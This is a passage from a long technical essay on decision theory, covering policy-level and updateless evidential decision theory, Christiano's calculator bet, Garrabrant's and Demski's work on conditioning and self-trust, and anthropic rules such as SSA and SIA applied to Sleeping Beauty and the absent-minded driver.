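EDT agents can also know too much about themselves. An ordinary EDT agent cannot assign an expected value to an act it is certain not to perform, and a policy-level EDT agent has the same problem with a policy it is certain not to follow. Such certainty sometimes leads an ordinary EDT agent to the right choice. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the only way to stop an ordinary EDT agent from paying in XOR blackmail is to make it certain that it will refuse.

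The common fix is to have the agent explore, choosing at random with some small probability ε, so that every policy has a positive probability. Everitt and colleagues similarly require the agent's model to leave some uncertainty about every act. They acknowledge that this makes the model wrong about the agent, which follows a fixed policy. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of induced uncertainty unsatisfactory.

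One reason is that the rare cases may be unrepresentative. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose the agent almost always takes the $1. Then it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, so taking the $100 has a news value of −$900. The agent therefore keeps taking the $1, which keeps its statistics accurate. Because there is nothing to observe in this problem, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, so a policy-level EDT agent can get stuck in the same way.

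Exploration can also break the correlations that the theory relies on. Suppose that Omega, in counterfactual mugging, foresees the agent's deliberate choice perfectly but not its random ones. If the agent usually pays, its rare random refusals occur when Omega has predicted payment, so refusing appears to be worth $5,000 and paying $4,950. If the agent usually refuses, its rare random payments occur when Omega has predicted refusal, so paying appears to be worth −$50 and refusing $0. Refusing looks $50 better in both cases, just as it would to a CDT agent who took the prediction as fixed. If Omega can also foresee the random choices, paying is again worth $4,950 and refusing $0. The designer therefore has to make the exploration random enough to give every policy some probability, but predictable to anyone who predicts the agent.

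Another way to explore is to forbid any act that the agent is more than 1 − ε confident of taking. Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* applies this rule to transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent that sees a full box B can infer that it will take one box, since otherwise the box would be empty. The rule then forces it to take both, which Demski calls a really weird reason to two-box. He no longer endorses the post's general direction, but he stands by most of its observations. A policy-level EDT agent avoids this problem because it does not condition on the full box. But if it applied the rule to policies, it could follow the best policy only if it were at most 1 − ε confident that it would.

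The same post describes an agent that learns the value of each act from experience. A perfect predictor never shows the agent a full box when it will take both boxes, so the agent never learns what happens if it sees a full box and takes both. A designer can make it take one box or two by choosing its initial belief about that case, and no later experience corrects that belief.

Ranking whole policies makes these difficulties worse because, as with UDT1.1, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. With two acts and 20 possible observations, there are 1,048,576 policies. If the agent explores 1% of the time and divides its exploration evenly among them, it tries a given policy about once in 105 million decisions. It will have almost no direct evidence about most policies, so its beliefs about them must come from general assumptions.

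### Whether policy-level EDT can replace FDT

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT" because it needs only correlations and so avoids FDT's problem with measuring logical interventions. They add that the two theories seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

Both theories recommend paying Omega and refusing in XOR blackmail, with the same expected values, because in FDT's graphs the predictions depend on the policy. They can differ when a cause of the policy also affects the outcome by another route, as the lesion does.

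Yudkowsky and Soares work out how an FDT agent would handle an unobservable lesion. They give the agent two possible utility functions, one for people who love smoking and one for people who slightly dislike it, without telling it which one it has. Each utility function has its own decision function. The agent supposes that the smoke-lovers' function returns "smoke", which leaves the probability p of the lesion unchanged. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so the agent smokes. Demski's robots are in nearly the same position, and the same method would have the smoke-lovers smoke, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

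Policy-level EDT and FDT also disagree in cases that don't involve smoking. Suppose that a gene makes people generous and also causes a disease that costs $100,000. The disease affects 10% of people whose policy is to pay Omega and 2% of those whose policy is to refuse. With the 99% predictor, a policy-level EDT agent now values paying at $4,900 − $10,000 = −$5,100 and refusing at $50 − $2,000 = −$1,950, so it refuses. An FDT agent holds the risk of disease fixed and pays, because paying is then better by $4,850. A defender of EDT can reply that a generous person would notice her generosity, and that the correlation would disappear once her policy took this feeling into account. That may be right for most people, but the defender has to argue for it for each such gene.

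David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but think his example, Newcomb's problem, does not establish this because FDT and other rival theories give the same answer as EDT there. The generous gene is a better test of policy-level EDT, because the agent refuses Omega only for the good news about its health, which refusing does not improve.

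Policy-level EDT's advantage over FDT in evidence is also smaller than it looks. To apply ordinary EDT, one can watch similar agents and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. A policy is harder to record. An observer who watches an agent see heads learns whether it got $10,000, but not whether it would have paid on tails. To find the correlations that policy-level EDT needs, the observer must read the agents' code, test them repeatedly or trust what they say about themselves. This is still easier than FDT's task, since the facts exist and someone could discover them.

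A reply to Demski's steelman suggests that updateless CDT and updateless EDT might agree for an agent that knows enough about itself. If the agent knows all the internal states that feed directly into its decision, nothing further back can correlate with that decision, so cutting the arrows into it in the causal graph changes nothing. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good idea of what causal graphs look like when the agent is uncertain about logical facts.

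Such an agent can also easily run into the zero-probability problem. If those states determine its policy and it can work out what they imply, it is certain which policy it will follow and assigns every other policy probability zero. To compare policies, it must know the states but not yet have worked out what they imply. It then needs probabilities conditional on a false statement about its own code. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an evidential form of FDT that would use such probabilities, but set it aside because no one had defined them.

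## Choosing single acts by their news value without updating

An agent can also rank single acts without updating, which leaves it far fewer options to compare than if it ranked whole policies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *EDT with updating double counts* that EDT should never have included an update, because an EDT agent that updates can count the same evidence twice.

### The calculator bet

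Christiano imagines being unsure whether 139,926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314,159, meaning that some whole number, when squared and divided by 314,159, leaves a remainder of 139,926. Call this statement X. He gives it a probability of 50% and then consults a calculator that gives a wrong answer at random 1% of the time. The calculator displays "true". By Bayes' rule X now has a probability of 0.99, so he should be willing to risk up to $99 to win $1 on it. But an EDT agent will risk almost a hundred times as much if:

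- it values the total money won by all of its copies, and doesn't care which copy wins it;
- the universe is so large that many copies of the agent face exactly this decision;
- it treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty;
- it first updates on its observations, then picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act.

Suppose that N copies each consult their own calculator. Every copy that sees "true" may take a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if X is false. The agent, having seen "true", reasons as follows:

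1. It updates, so X has a probability of 0.99.
2. If X is true, 0.99N copies saw "true". They all decide as the agent does, so if it bets, they win $0.99N between them.
3. If X is false, only 0.01N copies saw "true". If they bet, they lose $1,000 each, or $10N in total.
4. Betting is therefore worth 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, which is about $0.88N. Declining is worth nothing, so the agent bets.

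If the agent uses the prior in step 4, the bet is worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.505N, and the agent declines. Let L be the dollars at risk per dollar of winnings. The updating agent bets when 0.99 × 0.99 is greater than 0.01 × 0.01 × L, so it accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1. An agent that uses the prior compares 0.5 × 0.99 with 0.5 × 0.01 × L, so it accepts odds only up to 99 to 1.

The agent makes this mistake only if it both updates and has impartial values. An agent that updated but cared only about its own winnings would compare 0.99 with 0.01 × L, and would also stop at 99 to 1. The mistake also requires copies, but a hundred in one building would be enough, as long as more of them see "true" when X is true. If they all read the same display, they would all see the same answer, right or wrong, so the number of bettors would not depend on X and the agent would again stop at 99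 to 1. The assumption about mathematics matters only because X is a mathematical statement. Christiano chose one because it has the same truth value for every copy, but a claim about the value of a physical constant would work just as well.

### Updating as a description of the calculation

The updating agent uses the display once to raise the probability of X, and again when it works out that more copies see "true" if X is true. Christiano drops the update, because he thinks an EDT agent cannot stop counting copies. It cares about all its copies and treats its own act as evidence about what the others do, so it has to add up the results for everyone whose decision matches its own.

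The agent loses nothing by this, because the counting already does the work of Bayes' rule. From the prior, the bet is worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $L.

On average, 0.5N copies see "true". Dividing by that number gives 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $L, which is what a gambler would calculate after updating. Dai's agent calculated its forecasts in the urn problem the same way.

Christiano concludes that updating describes what happens inside EDT's expected utility calculation, and that the agent should not update its probabilities before the calculation. The usual arguments for updating, he says, are about betting. Some rely on counting the observers across possible worlds who would have seen what you see. Others are Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose probabilities break certain rules will accept a set of bets sure to lose money. These arguments limit the odds at which an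 agent should bet, but if "belief" means betting odds, beliefs are an output of the EDT calculation. Christiano thinks other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can still guide the choice of prior.

He likewise regards causation as a helpful description of good decision making that EDT doesn't need as an input.

One reader asked why the argument singles out EDT, since an updating agent that chooses its algorithm's output everywhere, as in updateful FDT, would count its copies the same way. A reply under Christiano's post accepted this and extended the argument to all non-causal theories. A CDT agent is different because it considers only the bet it causes. If it ignored the display, it would give X a probability of one half and refuse to risk more than $1 to win $1, so it needs the update to make sensible choices in everyday cases.

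### Objections to the argument

One commenter defended the bet at 1,000 to 1. If every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays, 99% of them win and 1% lose whether X is true or false, so the odds should be 99 to 1. In Christiano's version, the copies that see "false" do not bet, so if X is true, no copy loses. The commenter considered this a real improvement that justifies odds of 1,000 to 1.

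Calculated from the prior, the bet loses $4.505 per copy on average. This average already includes the advantage that no copy loses when X is true. Before looking at their calculators, the copies would all agree not to take the bet.

Another reader instead attributed the mistake in this example to leaving out the copies that saw "false". If the agent regards those copies as deciding along with it, and they get a matching bet on the opposite answer, then even an updating agent won't accept odds beyond 99 to 1. But this remedy depends on the bookmaker offering bets to those copies as well as to the ones that saw "true".

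In a thought experiment from a further comment, many copies of a machine-learning system play repeatedly and learn from a reward equal to their total winnings. In each round, only the copies that saw "true" or only those that saw "false" get an offer. When the bet wins, 99% of the copies have just taken it and learn to take it again, but when it loses, only 1% have taken it and learn to avoid it. The system therefore learns to bet even though this loses money on average.

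One critic argued that Christiano's agent does not follow EDT because its utility depends on copies in other possible worlds and so is not a function of the outcome. The reply was that these copies live on different planets in one large world, so a single outcome can include them all.

The most important limit on the argument concerns small worlds. An agent could discard only the worlds in which nobody sees what it sees, and leave the weights of the others in their original proportions. In the calculator bet this discards nothing, because some copies see "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent bets at 99 to 1. In transparent Newcomb it discards every world in which box B is empty, so the agent takes both boxes. The calculator bet therefore shows that an impartial EDT agent should not make the usual update, but it doesn't show what the agent should do when it sees the million. Christiano's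 answer was that if a decision affects something in a world, it is unclear in what sense the agent doesn't exist there. He would discard only worlds that the decision doesn't affect, which makes no difference to the choice. (Others keep the update and change the agent's beliefs about which copy it is, and some object that such agents can lose money over a series of bets.)

### Evidence from a proof

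Christiano's argument covers observations, such as a calculator display. Someone might accept it and still want to update on the results of their own reasoning. A commenter under the post tried to extend the argument to this case. In the commenter's example, two independent statements, Y1 and Y2, each have a probability of one half, and X now means that both are true. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. Any copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and no copy has time to try both.

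The agent proves Y1 and updates, so its probability for X rises from one quarter to one half. If X is true, every copy has proved its statement and will bet on X if the agent does. If X is false, then Y2 is false, and only the half that proved Y1 will bet if the agent does. Because twice as many copies bet when X is true as when it is false, the agent accepts odds of up to 2 to 1.

Four cases are equally likely under the prior. In one, both statements are true and all the copies bet and win. In two, exactly one statement is true and half the copies bet and lose. In the last, nobody proves anything. The expected numbers of winners and losers are equal, so the fair odds are 1 to 1. At 2 to 1, the copies lose an average of 25 cents each if a winning bet pays $1.

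This version needs a stronger assumption than the calculator bet, because the agent must treat its decision as matching that of copies who proved a different statement. If it counts only the copies who proved Y1, their number is the same whether X is true or false, and it bets at 1 to 1 even after updating. Another commenter argued that this is the only real difference between the two bets, and that the use of proof doesn't matter. Replacing Y1 and Y2 with claims about two cosmological constants, each settled by a decisive experiment, would give the same result.

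The commenter who proposed the example considers it weaker than the empirical one, partly because such situations are rarer. Nobody in the discussion settled how an agent that refuses to update should treat new mathematics or a hypothesis it had not thought of before. The calculator bet requires an agent that can reason well about copies and probabilities, and this reasoning may change what the agent believes.

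### Whom the agent cares about

For transparent Newcomb, Christiano suggests that the difference between updating and not updating is a difference in values, though he is less confident of this than of his main argument. Suppose someone splits him into copies A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each copy has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens.

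While neither copy knows which it is, both press, even if they are selfish. Each has an even chance of being A, so pressing is worth 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50. Now suppose A sees the letter "A" and B sees the letter "B". B's choice makes no difference, and A's choice depends on whether it cares about B. An updateless agent presses because it cares about every copy of itself, whatever that copy has seen. A selfish agent, in the usual sense, cares only about copies that have seen what it has, so it doesn't press.

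On this account, agents would want to make themselves updateless because any two agents may gain from agreeing to value each other's welfare. A and B are especially well placed to make such an agreement because they start out identical, which also makes it clear what terms would be fair.

Impartial agents in A's position press anyway if both copies exist. The hard case is when only one copy exists, because A would then give up a real dollar for someone who doesn't exist. Christiano suspects that the problem is the word "exist". He asks in what sense A doesn't exist if B receives money because of what A decides.

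In the comments, he and another contributor discussed two questions: whether you would help a recent copy of yourself that has had one different experience, and whether you would help a version of yourself that most people would say doesn't exist. The contributor thought that answering "yes" to both was clearly reasonable and that a selfish agent might sensibly answer "no" to both. An agent that helps only copies that "exist" in the ordinary sense may be confused about existence, and one that helps only those that don't may be confused about personal identity. Neither was sure whether a selfish agent should take one box in transparent Newcomb.

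The account is harder to apply to counterfactual mugging, where no real copy of the agent collects the $10,000 in a parallel world. An agent that values only what people actually receive, and knows that the coin landed tails, helps nobody by paying. It pays only if it also gives weight to what would have happened in a world it knows is not real. Dai's algorithm does this explicitly, because its utility function includes weights on different worlds. That makes refusing to update a matter of preference, as Christiano suggests, but the preference is unusual and does not follow from ordinary concern for other people.

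### The event the agent supposes

Christiano's rule is to compare acts by their expected utility under the prior, supposing that an agent of your kind, with your observations, performs each one. For an observation o and an act a, this is

E[U | I do a if I see o].

In a universe large enough that some copy sees o in every possible world, the condition is the ordinary event that the copies that see o do a. In a smaller universe, there may be worlds where nobody sees o, and the agent then needs to know in which of those worlds the condition is true. Garrabrant (2017) tackled this problem in *Conditioning on Conditionals* for an agent whose prior covers only its observation, act and utility.

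The simplest reading of "I do a if I see o" is "either I don't see o, or I do a". Logicians call this the material conditional. The only case it excludes is the one in which the agent sees o and does something else. Suppose that there are two possible observations and two possible acts, and that all four combinations are equally likely:

| Case | Prior | "Not o, or a" | Garrabrant's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
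| o, and a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o, and the other act | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Not o, and a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Not o, and the other act | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total probability of o | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With the simple reading, the three remaining cases share the lost quarter equally, and the probability of o falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In general, it becomes

P(o) × P(a | o) / [1 − P(o) × (1 − P(a | o))],

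which is lower than P(o) unless the agent was already certain to do a on seeing o, or certain about whether it would see o. The less likely it thought the act, the further the probability falls. The earlier example of hopping home in the rain had this fault.

Philosophers know the result from studying how people should learn from "if" sentences. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad say in *Learning From Conditionals* (2019) that Popper and Miller noticed it in 1983, and they defend it for cases where someone learns that A guarantees B. This information rules out some of the ways A could have been true, so A should become less probable. Even if this is right for someone receiving information, it is a poor guide for someone who is choosing, because an agent deciding whether to hop should not expect its decision to change the weather.

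### Conditioning on the conditional

Garrabrant's proposal is to find a new distribution Q that makes a certain given o, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior P. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log[P(i) / Q(i)],

where the sum runs over all the cases i. The measure is zero when P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value.

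Minimising D(Q‖P) gives the same 1/3 as the simple reading. With the order reversed, D(P‖Q) is infinite for every candidate Q, because Q must assign zero to a case that has positive probability under P. Garrabrant avoids this by requiring only that the conditional probability of a given o be x, finding the closest Q, and then letting x approach 1. The divergence splits into separate terms for the probability of o, for the acts given o, and for everything that happens without o. Whatever x is, the term for o is smallest when o has the same probability under Q as under P. So o keeps its probability of 1/2, and in the limit all of that probability goes to the case in which the agent does a.

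The answer depends on how the limit is taken. If the designer instead sets the probability of "o and not a" and lets it shrink to zero, the answer is 1/3 again. Garrabrant regards that limit as conditioning on the simple statement "not o, or a", and his own as conditioning on "a *given* o".

Eva and colleagues provide some independent support for his choice of measure. They discuss Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is equally likely to be in Red Territory or Blue Territory. Each territory contains two equally likely areas. She learns by radio that if she is in Red Territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company's area. Many people feel that this should not change her probability of being in Red Territory. Minimising D(Q‖P) lowers it to about 0.47, while minimising D(P‖Q) leaves it at 0.5. Eva and colleagues favour D(P‖Q), arguing that it best serves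 an agent that wants accurate beliefs.

However, they switch to the material conditional when the message is certain. If Judy learned that, given she was in Red Territory, the odds of being in the Second Company's area were 999 to 1, she would keep a probability of 1/2 for Red Territory. If she learned that being in Red Territory guaranteed being in the Second Company's area, that probability would drop to 1/3. Garrabrant's limit avoids this jump from 1/2 to 1/3.

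His proposal has a more serious cost. Under Q, the expected utility of doing a on seeing o is

P(o) × E[U | o, a] + P(not o) × E[U | not o].

Only E[U | o, a] varies with the act, and ordinary EDT maximises this same quantity after updating on o. An agent with a single decision to make therefore chooses as if it had updated. It refuses to pay Omega, because considering different acts on tails doesn't change what it expects on heads. Garrabrant pointed out that the agent believes it can never change the probability of its observation, which seems bad in transparent Newcomb.

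### Dancing and one-boxing

Demski's follow-up, *The Happy Dance Problem*, explains why adjusting the formula is not enough. An agent may receive money, and if it does, it can dance. Suppose the agent has $1,000 and a one-half chance of winning another $1,000,000 in a lottery. It would pay $1,000 to avoid the embarrassment of dancing, but thinks it is 99% likely to dance if it wins. Dancing doesn't affect the draw, so the agent should not dance.

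Now take transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor and an agent that begins with an even chance of being someone who would take one box on seeing the million. If box B is empty, it takes both boxes. The two problems have the same probabilities:

| Lottery | Transparent Newcomb | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, dance | Full, one box | 0.495 | $1,000,000 |
| Win, don't dance | Full, both boxes | 0.005 | $1,001,000 |
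| Lose | Empty, both boxes | 0.5 | $1,000 |

A rule that uses only these numbers must treat dancing and one-boxing alike. Under the simple reading, "dance if I win" is worth about $497,990 and "don't dance if I win" about $10,901, because not dancing is so unexpected that it looks like evidence of losing. So the agent dances, which is a mistake, and takes one box in transparent Newcomb, which is correct by the prior. Under Garrabrant's proposal, dancing is worth $500,500 and not dancing $501,000. The agent correctly doesn't dance, but also takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

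A reader objected that an updateless agent would never dance, so it is strange for its prior to make dancing likely. The reply under the post accepted that this was a serious issue with the set-up. But the two problems would still be indistinguishable by their probabilities alone if the agent were badly informed about itself.

Demski solves this by adding a basic notion of what the agent's code would do on each input. "The code dances on seeing money" is then true or false in every world, including those without money. In the lottery, the draw is independent of this fact, so supposing that the code doesn't dance removes equal shares of the winning and losing worlds, and the chance of winning stays at one half. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor responds to what the code would do. Supposing that the code takes one box on seeing the million raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to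 0.99, while supposing that it takes both lowers it to 0.01. The agent therefore doesn't dance in the lottery and takes one box in transparent Newcomb.

Eva and colleagues use a similar repair for an objection to the material conditional. Sarah learns from her sister that if it rains, they cannot have drinks at their hotel. This seems to be no evidence about rain, yet reading it as a material conditional makes rain less likely. Eva and colleagues add the separate fact that something, such as a wedding party, would keep the sisters from going inside if it rained. This fact is independent of the weather and holds on dry days too. Once Sarah also learns it, her probability of rain returns to what it was.

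The new variable needs probabilities that connect it to everything else. In Demski's approach, these must make the code's response independent of a lottery but closely related to a prediction. One commenter complained that this assumes all the counterfactual information the agent needs without explaining where it comes from. Another, commenting on *The Happy Dance Problem*, suspected that the approach would duplicate causal reasoning.

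Garrabrant had considered changing the decisions of several instances of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head. In transparent Newcomb, that instance's response to a full box could then affect what the real agent sees. But he found this unsatisfying because the designer has to know in advance where all the instances are.

### Acting as if one had updated

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the act-level rule with the agent's policy as a term in the agent's own language. On observing o, the agent picks the act a with the highest

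E[U | π\*(o) = a],

computed from the prior, where π\* is the agent's name for whatever policy it actually follows. They read the condition as roughly "I do a". If the agent hasn't yet worked out its own policy, the condition is neither a contradiction nor a certainty, so the agent can compare different acts.

They also explain when such an agent will act as if it had updated. For any condition φ, its expected utility splits into one branch for each possible observation o:

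E[U | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) × E[U | φ, o].

If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the expected utility in any branch except the one the agent has observed, the agent can ignore the other branches and will choose as it would after updating. Both conditions hold in the lottery. φ changes the probabilities of the branches in transparent Newcomb and the utility on heads in counterfactual mugging. Garrabrant's proposal makes both conditions true in every problem, so his agent always acts as if it had updated.

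Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 and might have given $100. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of the side on which Omega asks is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. The agent doesn't update in either case, but in the first its choice depends on the tosses it saw because Omega's reward depends on what it would do after those tosses.

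### Why choose one act at a time

An agent that ranks single acts can fail to coordinate with copies that see different things, as in the example of the numbered copies. Dai thinks, in a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, that UDT1 can probably coordinate some of these copies. Demski and colleagues still prefer UDT1 to UDT1.1 as a model of a realistic agent, because a powerful agent cannot work out its response to every possible observation in one calculation and has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They also want to avoid conditioning on infinite policies.

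This raises the question of whether the agent, when it acts, can trust what it will decide later. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would have no reason to modify itself. UDT1.1 provably has no such reason if the environment rewards only outward behaviour, because a policy that includes self-modification can then do no better than one that behaves the same way without it. But a UDT1.1 agent has already chosen its whole policy at once, so it never has to trust a later decision.

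For UDT1, they first assume that the agent faces no coordination problems, meaning that whenever some whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good when considered separately. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the result depends mostly on this assumption, so they prove another result in which the agent knows only that its later choice will come from the UDT1 rule. That proof allows each self-modification to change just one response. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice accurately, or too highly, before knowing what the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

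## Keeping the update and changing beliefs about where one is

An agent that updates on everything it sees can still make the choices that are best according to its prior, provided it is unsure who or where it is. For example, a predictor in Newcomb's problem might simulate the agent to predict its choice, and the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, taking only box B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If it is the original, taking only box B costs $1,000. As long as the simulation cares about what the original wins, one-boxing is therefore better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

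The same reasoning works in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs a simulation only if the coin lands heads, and the simulated agent sees tails and is asked for $100. An agent that sees tails is then as likely to be simulated as real, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as under the prior. The agent has updated on seeing tails, but this doesn't show that the coin really landed tails.

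### Two rules for self-location

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell these awakenings apart, and philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes.

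The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who see what the agent sees. A world with prior probability P(w) and n such observers gets a new probability proportional to P(w) × n. Tails contains two such awakenings and heads contains one, so Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3. People who accept this answer are called thirders.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) as a rule under which an agent keeps the ordinary probabilities of the worlds it could be in and, within each world, treats itself as a random pick from a "reference class" of observers. The minimal reference class contains only observers who see exactly what the agent sees. With this class, the agent discards worlds that contain no such observer, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest,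 and divides each world's probability evenly among the observers in it. Beauty then gives heads a probability of 1/2, which makes her a halfer.

The choice of class matters if someone then tells her that it is Monday. She stays at 1/2 with the minimal class but moves to 2/3 with a class containing all the awakenings. Below, "SSA" means the version with the minimal class unless otherwise stated.

Neither rule determines how Beauty should bet. Suppose that at every awakening she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. The most she will pay depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

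| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| EDT | 67 cents | 80 cents |

Under the prior, a policy of buying at price c is worth 0.5 × 2 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × c, which is positive up to 67 cents. A CDT agent with SIA reaches this price because it gives tails a probability of 2/3. An EDT agent with SSA gives tails only 1/2, but reaches the same price because it reasons that if the coin landed tails, it buys two winning tickets. A CDT agent with SSA doesn't count the second awakening at all, while an EDT agent with SIA counts it twice, once in its beliefs and once in its winnings, which is the mistake Christiano found in the calculator bet.

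Armstrong notes that EDT with SSA generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with SIA, so nobody can infer Beauty's beliefs or decision theory from what she does. He also stresses that the right bet depends on how much she values her other awakenings. An EDT agent that cares only about its winnings at the current awakening will pay 50 cents with SSA and 67 cents with SIA. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems.

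### The absent-minded driver

In Sleeping Beauty, the number of awakenings depends on a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a problem in which it depends on the agent's own choices. A driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the two intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. The best he can do is to continue with some probability p whenever he reaches an intersection. Before he sets out, this plan is worth

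4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Suppose that the driver adopts this plan and reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so by SIA the probability that he is at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he follows CDT, he considers changing only what he does now and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other intersection:

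- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. For any p, the value of continuing minus the value of exiting is (4 − 6p) / (1 + p), which is zero only at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore the only one that a CDT driver with SIA can stick to. With SSA, he would give the first intersection a probability of 2/3, so continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, and he would abandon the plan.

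Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who, on reaching an intersection, can choose a new probability of continuing, which applies to this intersection and any later one. If he still assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, he now wants to continue with probability only 1/3. The only plan he would not revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 at the outset. They found both ways of reasoning intuitively appealing and neither valid in every case.

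An EDT driver treats his choice of p as evidence about what he does at both intersections. With SSA, he divides the probability of each complete route evenly among the intersections on it. His expected utilities at the intersections then add up to 4p − 3p², so he continues with probability 2/3. With SIA, he gives double weight to routes that reach both intersections, so he maximises 2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p) and continues with probability about 0.53. That plan is worth only about 1.28 at the outset.

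### Why the best policy is stable

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a more general result about agents that see only their current observation at each step and remember nothing earlier. If a policy is best according to the prior, a CDT agent that uses SIA and expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it. The result covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy's decision can count as one of the steps. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same result for their class of problems.

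To see why it holds, suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to do a when it sees o. The effect on the policy's prior value is a sum over the situations in which the agent sees o. Each term is the expected number of times the agent is in that situation, multiplied by the gain from doing a there once. SIA assigns probabilities in proportion to these expected numbers. So if a CDT agent with SIA expected to gain from switching to a, a small shift towards a would raise the policy's prior value, and the policy could not have been the best. For the driver, the slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, which is the CDT driver's advantage from continuing multiplied by 1 + p, the expected number of intersections he reaches.

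Caspar Oesterheld replied with a counterpart for EDT with SSA. Suppose that an agent sees o and considers doing a, while its responses to other observations stay fixed:

1. The agent discards every history in which nobody sees o and rescales the rest.
2. It divides each remaining history's probability among the instances that see o. All of them do a if it does, so the shares add up to the original probability when it computes expected utility.
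3. What the agent does on seeing o can't affect whether it ever sees o, so the rescaling is the same for every act, and the discarded histories add the same amount to each.

The agent therefore picks the act with the highest prior value, given its other responses. This argument also assumes that the predictor's copy counts as someone who sees o, since otherwise step 3 can fail.

### Stable policies that are not the best

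The converse of Taylor's result is false. Dai showed this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second, and 2 for driving past both. The driver should always continue. But if he expects always to exit, he concludes that he must be at the first intersection, and that if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0. This reasoning, which Dai called "obviously crazy", leads a CDT driver with SIA to exit and get 1 instead of 2.

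The plan of continuing with probability p is now worth (1 − p) + 2p². The driver is also indifferent at p = 1/4, where the plan is worth 0.875, less than any other plan. So CDT with SIA is compatible with the best plan, the worst plan, and a plan in between. An EDT driver with SSA compares whole plans, so he always continues.

Demski at first equated both combinations with UDT1 but withdrew this claim after Dai's example. Dai ranked them by how well they coordinate. CDT with SIA cannot coordinate even instances that see the same thing. EDT with SSA can, but in Oesterheld's version it cannot coordinate instances that see different things. In the earlier example, the copies get $100 if both press the first button and $200 if both press the second. If they wear different numbers and each expects the other to press the first, neither will switch. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player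 Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats these pairings of beliefs and decision theory as equilibrium concepts, alternatives to the standard of being best by the prior.

### Predictors that do not run copies

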